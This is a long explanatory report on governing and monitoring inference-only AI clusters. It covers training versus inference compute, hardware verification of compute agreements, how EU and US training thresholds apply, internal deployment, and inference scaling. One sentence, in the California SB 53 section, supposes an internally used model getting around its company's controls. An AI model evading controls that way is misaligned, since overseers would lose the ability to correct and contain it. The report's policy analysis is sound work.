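# Inference-only compute clusters: how to govern and monitor them

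## How a cluster that runs models differs from one that trains them

An AI cluster is a group of specialised chips, usually in one data centre, connected by a fast network so that they work as a single machine. Companies use clusters for training and for inference. Training creates a model by processing a very large body of text or other data and repeatedly adjusting the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the finished model to produce output, without changing the weights. Every chatbot answer and every step an AI agent takes is inference. An inference cluster does only inference.

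The distinction matters to governments because most rules for powerful AI are based on the number of operations used to train a model. A cluster that only runs finished models adds nothing to that number, however large the cluster is. Several proposals for verifying international agreements also rely on outsiders being able to tell training from inference, or to block training while permitting inference. Whether that is realistic depends on what the chips do in each case.

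### One training step

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the main stage of training, the model predicts the next token at each position in a text, and the training software changes the weights to make the correct token more likely. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on large clusters, divides the work on a single chip into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer step. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of text through the model's layers and measures the error in the predictions. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first and calculates each weight's gradient, which is how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the error. In the optimizer step, it uses the gradients to adjust every weight slightly.

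A large run needs one more operation, gradient synchronisation. Many copies of the model, each on its own group of chips, process different parts of the batch, so each copy finishes the backward pass with different gradients. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, from How To Scale Your Model, describes the simplest arrangement, in which the copies combine their gradients at the end of every step, before any of them updates its weights. All the copies then make the same update and start the next step identical. Hugging Face puts the usual batch size at 4 million to 60 million tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained on 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, which comes to more than 230,000 steps, each with its own exchange of gradients.

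Training also takes far more memory than inference. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the weights, gradients and optimizer's running averages take up 112 GB, more than the 80 GB on an Nvidia H100 chip. Inference on the same model needs about 14 GB, at two bytes per weight. Training chips also have to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. The chapter *All About Transformer Inference* in *How To Scale Your Model* estimates these at around 2.5 TB for Llama 2 13B, an older open model from Meta whose weights take up 26 GB.

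### One inference request

An inference request begins with prompt reading, or prefill. The chips process all the prompt's tokens together, in effectively one large forward pass, and produce the first token of the answer. The next stage is token generation, or decode. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model produces them one at a time, and an answer of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 forward passes in sequence. Unlike training, inference has no backward pass, so the chips have no gradients to exchange.

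The server stores some intermediate results for each earlier token in a key-value (KV) cache and reuses them, because reprocessing the whole text for every new token would make long answers extremely slow. The cache grows with the length of the text, and every request needs its own. For Llama 2 13B, the cache for a single text of 8,192 tokens takes up 6.7 GB, about a quarter of the size of the model. Later designs have reduced the cache's size considerably, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

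### Operations per token

The usual measure of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. In a forward pass, each parameter costs about two of them per token: one multiplication by an input and one addition to a running total. The backward pass costs about four, because it contains two matrix products of the same size as the one in the forward pass. One product gives the gradients of the weights, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the resulting rule of thumb:

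- Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.
- Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, for prompt and answer alike.

EleutherAI's *transformer math* traces the rule to papers on scaling laws from OpenAI and DeepMind, which also tested it experimentally.

DeepSeek-V3 makes a convenient example, since its developers published the necessary figures. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and only the active parameters enter the calculation. The main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens:

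6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Now suppose that a user sends the finished model a prompt of 2,000 tokens and gets an answer of 500:

2 × 37 billion × 2,500 ≈ 1.9 × 10^14 FLOP

The training run therefore took as much arithmetic as about 18 billion such requests. Inference overtakes training in total arithmetic once the model has processed three times as many tokens in service as it did in training, which a popular model can do.

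The rule is approximate. For DeepSeek-V3, it gives 222 billion FLOP per training token, while *How DeepSeek Did It* gives 250 billion. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, the rule gives 2,430 billion and the reported figure is 2,448 billion. The rule leaves out attention, which relates each token to earlier ones. Attention's share of the computation rises with the length of the text, but in a large model it becomes the largest part only at around 64,000 tokens. An error of 10 or 15 percent is harmless for most governance purposes, because the thresholds that matter are a factor of ten apart.

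### Why memory speed usually limits generation

The number of operations a cluster can perform per second is a poor guide to how fast it can generate text. Chips must fetch weights from memory before using them, and modern chips calculate much faster than they fetch. imec's *What is your GPU* puts the break-even point for Nvidia's B200 at about 280 operations per byte moved, below which part of the arithmetic hardware is idle.

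Reading a prompt easily meets this threshold, because the chip fetches each weight once and applies it to hundreds or thousands of tokens. When generating text for a single user, the chip applies each weight to one token and then has to fetch all the weights again for the next. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts generation at one or two operations per byte, less than 1 percent of what a B200 needs. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that when Llama 2 13B runs on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, fetching the weights and one full KV cache takes about 5 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic for that token would take about 0.02 milliseconds.

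Operators partly solve this problem by batching, which means generating tokens for many users at once so that each fetched weight is used for all of them. A TPU v5e needs about 240 simultaneous requests to keep its arithmetic units fully busy with the weights. But each user needs a separate KV cache, which limits the gain from batching. In the Llama example, going from 1 request to 16 raises the theoretical output from about 200 to 788 tokens per second. Increasing the batch to 240 would raise it only to 964, and the caches would no longer fit in memory.

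Newer models with smaller caches batch better, but generation still strains memory more than arithmetic. *FengHuang* (2025) calculates that Qwen3, a Chinese open model, moves roughly 100 times more data per operation when it generates than when it reads a prompt. In the simulations in *SPAD* (2025), however, arithmetic speed starts to matter for generation at large batch sizes, and memory can limit prompt reading when prompts are very short or very long. An inspector who finds chips with busy memory and idle arithmetic units has good reason to suspect token generation, but chips without that pattern may still be running inference.

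### Why inference servers can work apart

Because users' requests are independent of each other, a server that holds a complete copy of the model can answer one without any information from other servers, and if it fails, only its own requests are affected. During training, copies of the model have to exchange gradients. Otherwise, each would drift towards a different model, and the cluster would produce many poorly trained models instead of one good one. Low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo make these exchanges much less frequent but still require them.

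Servers exchange far more data when training a model than when running one. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) uses the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model the same size as DeepSeek-V3. Its gradients come to about 1.3 TB per training step. At roughly one step every ten seconds, each server has to send and receive on the order of 10^11 bytes per second. A 72-chip server that only takes in prompts and returns text needs about 10^6 bytes per second. In a small test on two servers, Sarbakysh and Moskvin found a gap of similar size.

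Two facts make this gap harder to use. First, a large model does not fit on one chip. A single copy may occupy dozens or even hundreds of chips, which exchange data intensively during inference as well as training, so only whole copies can work independently of each other. Second, many data centres now split prompt reading and generation between different machines, a practice that *HyPAIC* (2026) describes as common. The machine that reads the prompt then has to send the KV cache across the network, and a cache can run to gigabytes where the text itself is a few kilobytes. The estimate of 10^6 bytes per second covers only the text, so a network limit based on it could severely impair a real inference cluster unless both kinds of machine sit inside the same boundary.

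### Three meanings of "inference-only"

When an operator calls a cluster inference-only, the term may refer to the owner's current choice, a limit in the hardware or network, or a promise that others can check. These give very different degrees of assurance.

In everyday use, an inference-only cluster is one whose owner chooses to run models on it because that is the most profitable or convenient use for the chips. Most of those chips could train models tomorrow. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia H800 chips and serves them on the same type. According to a DeepSeek text reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the company runs inference on all its servers at busy times of day and moves some of them to research and training at night, so an inspector who visited at a busy time would see only inference.

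Even chips designed for inference can usually train models too. Google's eighth generation of TPUs, announced in April 2026, consists of the 8t for training and the 8i for inference, with the 8i putting more emphasis on memory speed. But Google's announcement, *Our eighth generation TPUs* (Vahdat), says that both "can run various workloads", and Google Cloud describes both as supporting the full life cycle of a model. Training on the 8i would presumably cost more than on the 8t, but that is only a weak deterrent for an owner with no other chips.

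A limit in the hardware or network is more reliable because it holds whatever the owner would prefer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes fixed pods of chips with fast connections inside and severely restricted connections to anything outside. Each pod can hold a copy of a model and serve users, but gradients cannot pass between pods quickly enough for ordinary large-scale training. An owner could still train a small model, or adjust an existing one, within a single pod.

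Under a checkable promise, the chips can still train models, but the operator (the prover) must give an outside party (the verifier) convincing evidence that they have not. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses a version in which the prover shows that no undeclared workloads ran on the cluster. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a bookkeeping method in which the prover accounts for every workload and all idle time. The total must match the chips' full capacity, leaving no room for a hidden training run.

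The literature on verification repeatedly contrasts built-in limits with promises that can be checked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as the difference between showing that chips are incapable of a large training run and showing that they are not taking part in one. Evidence that chips are not taking part is useful only while training can be distinguished from inference. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that cloud providers could already make this distinction using non-confidential data, most of which they have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that this is currently possible but warns that it may become harder as training and inference converge.

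### The example site

Many of the practical questions depend on a cluster's size, so the example here is an imaginary site with 100 MW of IT power, which is the peak draw of the computing equipment without cooling. Its chips follow the mix of Nvidia hardware that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses for the end of 2025, which gives roughly 945 H100-equivalents (H100e) per megawatt. One H100e is the rated 8-bit speed of an H100, or 1,979 trillion FLOP per second. Nvidia's chips run at half their 8-bit rate at 16-bit precision, which stores numbers in more detail (Finn, *How fast can an LLM go?*).

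| Property | Example site |
|---|---|
| IT power | 100 MW |
| Capacity | about 95,000 H100e |
| Physical chips | about 35,000 of the Hopper generation (H100, H200) and 24,000 of the newer Blackwell generation |
| Peak speed, 8-bit | about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | about 9.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s |

This site is large by current standards but not exceptional. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 18 times as much.

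If the owner connected the chips for training, the site, running at half its peak 16-bit speed, could perform the arithmetic of DeepSeek-V3's main training run in under 20 hours. A real run would take longer, since a batch of fixed size can keep only a limited number of chips busy. For inference, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 prompt tokens and 22,300 generated tokens per second for each server of eight H100s. If every H100e at the site performed like one of those H100s, and half the servers processed prompts while the other half generated text, the site would generate about 130 million tokens per second. At that rate, it would take about 31 hours to generate as much text as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on.

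That figure is rougher than the one for training. H100e measures arithmetic capacity, and the servers that generated text in the LMSYS test used only about a tenth of their rated 8-bit capacity. Two sites with the same H100e but different memory could generate very different amounts of text.

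## Whether a training threshold reaches an inference cluster

Training thresholds apply to models and the companies that develop them. To determine whether a threshold reaches a cluster, an official has to look at the models running there and check which computation the law counts, who carried it out, and what event triggers the legal duty.

Suppose a hosting company downloads DeepSeek-V3 and serves it to customers from the example site. DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the model's main training run, which is below both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26. The host could run the site at full load for years without crossing either threshold. If the site instead belongs to a laboratory that trained its own model elsewhere with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and sells access to it in the EU and California, the laboratory has duties under both laws, and those duties would be the same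 if the site were a tenth of the size.

### Why legislators chose training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued for counting training operations. A developer can easily calculate the number from the sizes of the model and its training data. Companies plan large runs in advance, so the developer can do this before training starts, and a regulator can learn of a model before anyone uses it. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Most importantly, more training compute tends to reduce a model's error, lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk.

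None of those links is exact, and Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk. They recommend thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. They note that before a model is released, nobody knows how many users it will have. Nobody knows how much compute serving those users will take either, so serving compute would make a poor first filter.

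Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training, the large initial run, and to leave out fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model with further data. Fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, and many companies might fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which would require a new calculation each time. But they acknowledged that changes made after pre-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and that pre-training might one day matter less.

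According to Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on synthetic data (training data that a model generates) and on further training in reasoning. Both involve running models at scale. Using more compute to run a finished model can also improve its answers, and training thresholds don't count that compute.

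### What the EU counts

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

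The Act's definition is short, so the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under their general rule, providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and anything else that directly changes the weights, so reinforcement learning counts.

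Some inference also counts toward the training threshold. A developer that trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible must include the forward passes that generated the data. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. Rollouts, the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, fit the same rule, although the guidelines do not name them.

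The Commission's treatment of discarded samples is stricter than some in the industry wanted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises an industry forum's guidelines for leaving out discarded branches of a training run, and proposes counting all the computation a project uses. The Commission counts less than this, with exclusions including safety testing, failed experiments whose results the developer throws away, and synthetic data that anyone can obtain. It also excludes the computation that trained a "parent" model used for distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one's output, but it counts the computation used to run the parent to produce private training data.

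Ordinary serving does not count toward a training threshold, because it neither changes the weights nor produces training data. Once a model is covered, though, an increase in inference compute can require an updated report on it under the EU's Code of Practice, which providers can sign voluntarily to show compliance (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). The provider judges whether the increase is material.

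A host that modifies someone else's model can itself become a provider. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which the example site could perform in under seven hours at half its peak 16-bit speed. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications today come close to a third.

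### What the American state laws count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition does not mention synthetic data. A regulator could argue that the compute used to generate it was "for" the training run, and a developer could reply that the legislature listed what it wanted to include. The case for counting rollouts is clearer, since reinforcement learning requires them.

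| Computation | EU AI Act, 10^25 | California SB 53, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning: weight updates | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning: rollouts | Counts under the general rule | Probably counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Unclear |
| Ordinary serving | Does not count | Does not count |

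California's duties fall on "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a frontier model and have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computation to cross the training threshold. A host that downloads a finished frontier model and serves it is therefore not covered, even if it lightly fine-tunes the model. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

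New York's RAISE Act also uses a training threshold of 10^26, and Kwon and Casper describe its provisions on internal use as nearly identical to California's. It adds a requirement that large frontier developers register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. Because the requirement covers operating a model, a large developer that trained its model in Texas must register if it runs the model at a site in New York. But the register lists only developers, not which models they run internally or how capable those models are.

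Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit could cover how a developer runs its models, but a company that only hosts other developers' models would not need one. Whether synthetic data counts in New York or Illinois depends on each state's definition, which may differ from California's.

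These definitions may change. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update them, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

### A year of serving at the example site

The Commission's guidelines include a formula for estimating computation from hardware: the number of chips, multiplied by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed achieved. Providers use it for training, but the arithmetic works equally well for inference. For the example site, take 95,000 H100e for one year, with a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30 percent:

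95,000 × 31.5 million × 989 trillion × 0.30 ≈ 9 × 10^26 FLOP

In a year, the site would perform nine times as many operations as California's training threshold of 10^26 and about 90 times as many as the EU's of 10^25, but none of them would count as training. It would pass the EU's number after about four days and California's after about six weeks. If it served only DeepSeek-V3, a year's work would use as much compute as about 270 of that model's main training runs.

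The 30 percent figure is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a busy site. At the speeds in the LMSYS test, an equal mix of servers reading prompts and servers generating text would average about 35 percent of the 16-bit peak. A site with quiet nights would average less. Using the 8-bit peak with the same 30 percent would double the total to about 1.8 × 10^27. None of these changes would alter the legal result.

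A training threshold could apply to an inference cluster if the owner uses the cluster's output to train a model. If the site spent a little over four days generating private training data for a new model, that compute alone would put the model over the EU's threshold before its training began. The chips would be doing the same kind of work as when they serve customers, so an inspector could not tell from the hardware whether the threshold applied and would need to know where the generated text went.

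The case is harder when a company uses a model to answer customers' questions and later trains a new model on the answers. On a literal reading of the guidelines, the company should count the forward passes that produced the answers, because the answers are synthetic data and are not public. But the company would have performed that computation anyway, and the Commission's examples do not address data first generated for another purpose. A company close to the threshold would have good reason to ask the Commission before deciding whether to count it.

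### Models that never leave the company

A laboratory can also keep a model for its own staff. The example site might then run thousands of copies on research without serving any customers. Laboratories already keep models internal for limited periods. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The training total for such a model may be far above the threshold, but the duty applies only if something has happened to start it.

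Under EU law, a company normally becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by placing it on the EU market. The Commission interprets this to include using a model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A model that moderates posts on a public platform would probably qualify, but it is much less certain that a model that only helps researchers design the next model would.

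Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, but finds the arguments for coverage stronger. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service, which includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, adds that a company places its model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools, permissions and access to a company's code to do useful research, so almost every important internal model becomes part of such a system.

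There are two main objections to coverage. The first is that, for general-purpose models, the article on the Act's scope mentions only placing on the market, so the argument for coverage depends on a recital to extend that scope. The second is that the Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo replies that the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. He compares the exemption with the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work with small quantities in controlled conditions. A laboratory running thousands of copies of a model to build its next commercial product does not fit that description well. Kwon and Casper also think that commercial AI development should not qualify for the exemption.

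The argument for coverage seems stronger than the argument against it where the staff using the model are in the EU. It is weaker if the laboratory's site and researchers are all in the United States, because the "own use" would then take place outside the EU. The Act could still apply if the system's output were used in the EU, but internal research might produce no such output until the next model went on sale. Kwon and Casper find that even where the Act applies, regulators would mostly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures, because the Code of Practice ties its detailed model reports to market release.

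California avoids part of this problem, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training. A large frontier developer must publish a plan that covers the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's controls. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. A company must report a critical safety incident involving its model within 15 days, whether or not it has released the model. New York requires similar summaries and gives companies 72 hours to report incidents.

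These duties give the states far less information than an inspection would. Both laws require summaries, but neither gives regulators a way to check them against the underlying tests. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, amendments to SB 53 removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure, so only the state sees the summaries. Companies must review risks before using a model "extensively" internally, but Kwon and Casper note that neither state defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of copies, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A site that ran only internal work for a year would surely qualify, while a few hundred chips might not.

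A well-funded laboratory that kept all its models internal could also stay below the revenue test's $500 million threshold while operating a very large cluster. It would still have to report incidents in California, but it would not have to provide the plan or the summaries unless its affiliates had enough revenue to put it over the threshold.

As introduced in September 2025, the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying. Because the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, a company that never released its model would not face the ban. Officials also might not know that the company had anything to request.

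### The order that counted clusters

The United States briefly had a rule that applied to clusters directly. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order is best known for its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, describes it as the first compute threshold in force. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

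Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the cluster rule covered machines in a single data centre, connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI". The rule applied even if no one had trained or released a model. Whether the example site reached that capacity depends on the precision used, because its 8-bit peak of 1.9 × 10^20 is well above the threshold and its 16-bit peak of 9.4 × 10^19 is just below. The words "theoretical maximum" support using the 8-bit figure. That figure is also relevant to training, since DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for training V3 at 8 bits.

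The phrase "for training AI" is the main source of doubt about whether the threshold covered an inference cluster. If it referred to the owner's purpose, a company could have avoided reporting by declaring that it would only run models. The example site would have been covered whatever its owner ran if the phrase referred to what the machines could do. This second reading fits better with a theoretical maximum, which does not depend on actual use. Heim and Koessler also read the rule this way, describing it as a requirement that applied to anyone who merely possessed infrastructure that could train or deploy models.

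Even on that reading, the rule would have missed some very large inference sites. If an owner divided the example site into pods of 72 chips joined only by slow connections, the pods together would not meet the networking condition, and each pod alone would be hundreds of times below the 10^20 threshold. The site could still serve millions of users, or run thousands of copies of a model to work on the owner's research.

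## How much capability extra running compute adds

The owner of an inference site can use its chips to improve a model's results or to run more copies of the model, but computation used for one is not available for the other.

Inference scaling means using more running compute on a task to get a better result. A model can work on one attempt for longer, writing out its reasoning, using tools and correcting its mistakes. It can also make many separate attempts, with a test or another model used to pick the best. OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024. A hundredfold increase in running compute raised its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from about 20 percent to about 80 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

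### Ord's example

A model that improves this much while running might match one trained with far more compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27. The first model's training compute would be a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while the second's would be ten times California's threshold of 10^26.

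The arithmetic behind the example appears in an earlier version of the argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). It offers a rule of thumb in which each order of magnitude of extra inference is worth 0.7 orders of training:

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

That is about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 10^27. In the earlier version, Ord warned that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of training thresholds. In the later one, he says only that it complicates them, and he does not recommend abandoning them.

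The owner of the example site would have enough computing capacity to try this. With 10,000 times the usual compute, the 2,500-token request to DeepSeek-V3 would take about 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP. At 30 percent of its 16-bit peak, the site could complete about 15 such requests per second. Ord expects that people would at first use very large increases, perhaps 100,000-fold, on a few important tasks. Someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon, for instance, would need only a few good answers.

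### The exchange rate between training and inference

The first systematic estimates predate reasoning models. In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson collected results for several techniques, including repeated attempts at programming problems and deeper search in the board game Hex. They fitted curves to find combinations of training and inference compute that gave the same performance.

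For most language tasks, they expected that 1 to 2 extra orders of magnitude of inference compute would make up for about 1 order of magnitude less training compute. For tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts, 2 to 3 extra orders of inference would make up for about 2 fewer of training. The largest tradeoff, 5 to 6 extra orders of inference for 3 to 4 fewer of training, applied only where a computer can easily check answers and failed attempts do no harm. They had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics, and had low confidence in the estimate because it required extending a curve over twice the range of the data.

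Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, brought these rates into the legal debate. They state that 2 to 3 extra orders of magnitude of inference compute usually reduce the training compute needed by about 2 orders, after which capabilities plateau. In mathematics and coding, 5 to 6 extra orders reduce it by 3 to 4. Both rates come from the 2023 study, so they don't independently confirm it. The paper's worked example also contains a counting error. A developer raises the compute per request from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP, which the paper counts as three orders of magnitude instead of four.

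*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate that includes reasoning models. It combines public test results from the company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's figures for each model's training compute. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute and number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. The exchange rate between training compute and tokens comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. To score 70 percent, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million.

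Ruiloba Portilla reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute. That rate would require a factor of 25, but 1.6 million is 14 times 111,300, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within the 1 to 2 orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson expected.

Other uncertainties are larger than this discrepancy. The rate comes from one score on one test, and the training compute of most closed models is estimated because their developers do not disclose it. Ruiloba Portilla also measures inference in tokens, while a threshold is set in operations. A model with less training compute is usually smaller, so it uses fewer operations per token. Under an older Epoch AI rule of thumb, the compute for one inference rises with the square root of training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute would then use about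 a third as many operations per token, so 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as many operations. Developers have since moved away from the proportions behind that rule, but substituting inference for training probably still takes less extra compute than the token counts suggest.

| Estimate | Extra inference, orders of magnitude | Training saved, orders of magnitude | A 10^24 model would perform like |
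|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, most language tasks | 1 to 2 | about 1 | 10^25 |
| 2023, sequential reasoning | 2 to 3 | about 2 | 10^26 |
| 2023, answers that are cheap to check | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 | 10^27 to 10^28 |
| 2026, science questions | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1 | 10^25 |
| Rule of thumb behind Ord's example | 4 | 2.8 | 6 × 10^26 |

Ord's example fits these rates. If each order of magnitude of training compute saved takes 1.4 orders of inference compute, four orders of inference would save about 2.9 orders of training. At a rate of 1.2, they would save more than 3. But it is doubtful whether a model can keep making that exchange over four orders. On the 2023 estimates, most tasks would stop benefiting well before that point, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform at best like one trained with about 10^25 or 10^26. It would match a 10^27 model only on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

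### Where the returns stop

More inference compute can keep improving performance even as returns diminish. If every tenfold increase in tokens adds five percentage points to a score, each point takes more tokens than the last, but an owner with enough chips can keep raising the score. Once performance plateaus, more tokens add nothing, and a larger cluster doesn't help with that task. Ord acknowledges that current techniques often reach plateaus, and that getting past them takes substantial research and engineering.

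Ord's counterexample compares OpenAI's o3 with o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. On a test of abstract puzzles, o3 used 10,000 times as much compute and scored far higher. Part of the improvement came from o3 being better trained, so the comparison does not show that o1-mini could have made good use of that much compute.

Ruiloba Portilla finds that the average of the best scores levels off as token use rises in every half-year period studied, although newer models score higher for the same number of tokens. The run that used the most tokens usually did not score highest. This is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks, because the curves join different models that happened to use different numbers of tokens. A group of very long runs may include models that are merely verbose, so a flat curve does not show that any particular model had stopped improving.

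The same data suggest that the useful token budget is growing. On most of the tests, the best run of each half-year used more tokens than the best runs of earlier periods. The main exception was a test of reasoning over long documents. The gain per token showed no consistent trend. Each period's budget comes from a single run, so the estimates are noisy, but a plateau measured on models from 2024 is a poor guide to where models from 2026 will level off.

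*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), which covers five models in four domains, provides more direct evidence for plateaus. Each agent started afresh at every budget and had to keep working until it had used the budget up. Accuracy generally rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and some agents got worse from the start. The growing record of earlier steps interfered with the agents' reasoning, and they lost correct answers they had found with smaller budgets.

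The strongest evidence against a general plateau comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far larger compute budgets than usual on five benchmarks. They added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models. When a model's working record grew too long, it replaced the older part with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers in each attempt. In one condition they were told whether each answer was right, and in the other they were told only that the answer had been received.

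McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as flat if, at the end of the tested range, it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Largest budget per attempt, tokens | Models still improving at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 10 million | All six |
| Capture-the-flag hacking tasks | 50 million | All ten |
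| The Last Ones (a simulated 32-step cyberattack) | 100 million | Three of five |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 5 million | One of six without feedback, two with it |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | Some |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | None |

In these results, leading models still improved with more inference compute. On FrontierMath, going from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added an average of 11.7 percentage points, although the sample was only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, one of the tests on which Ruiloba Portilla found a plateau, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points. Gains were small where the usual budgets were already large. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling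 the budget from 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

Much of the disagreement with the agent study comes from scoring. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one, so their curves cannot fall. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores dropped on most benchmarks, most sharply on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The agent study recorded such losses as a decline in accuracy. Summarising old material probably also helped the Institute's models work productively for longer.

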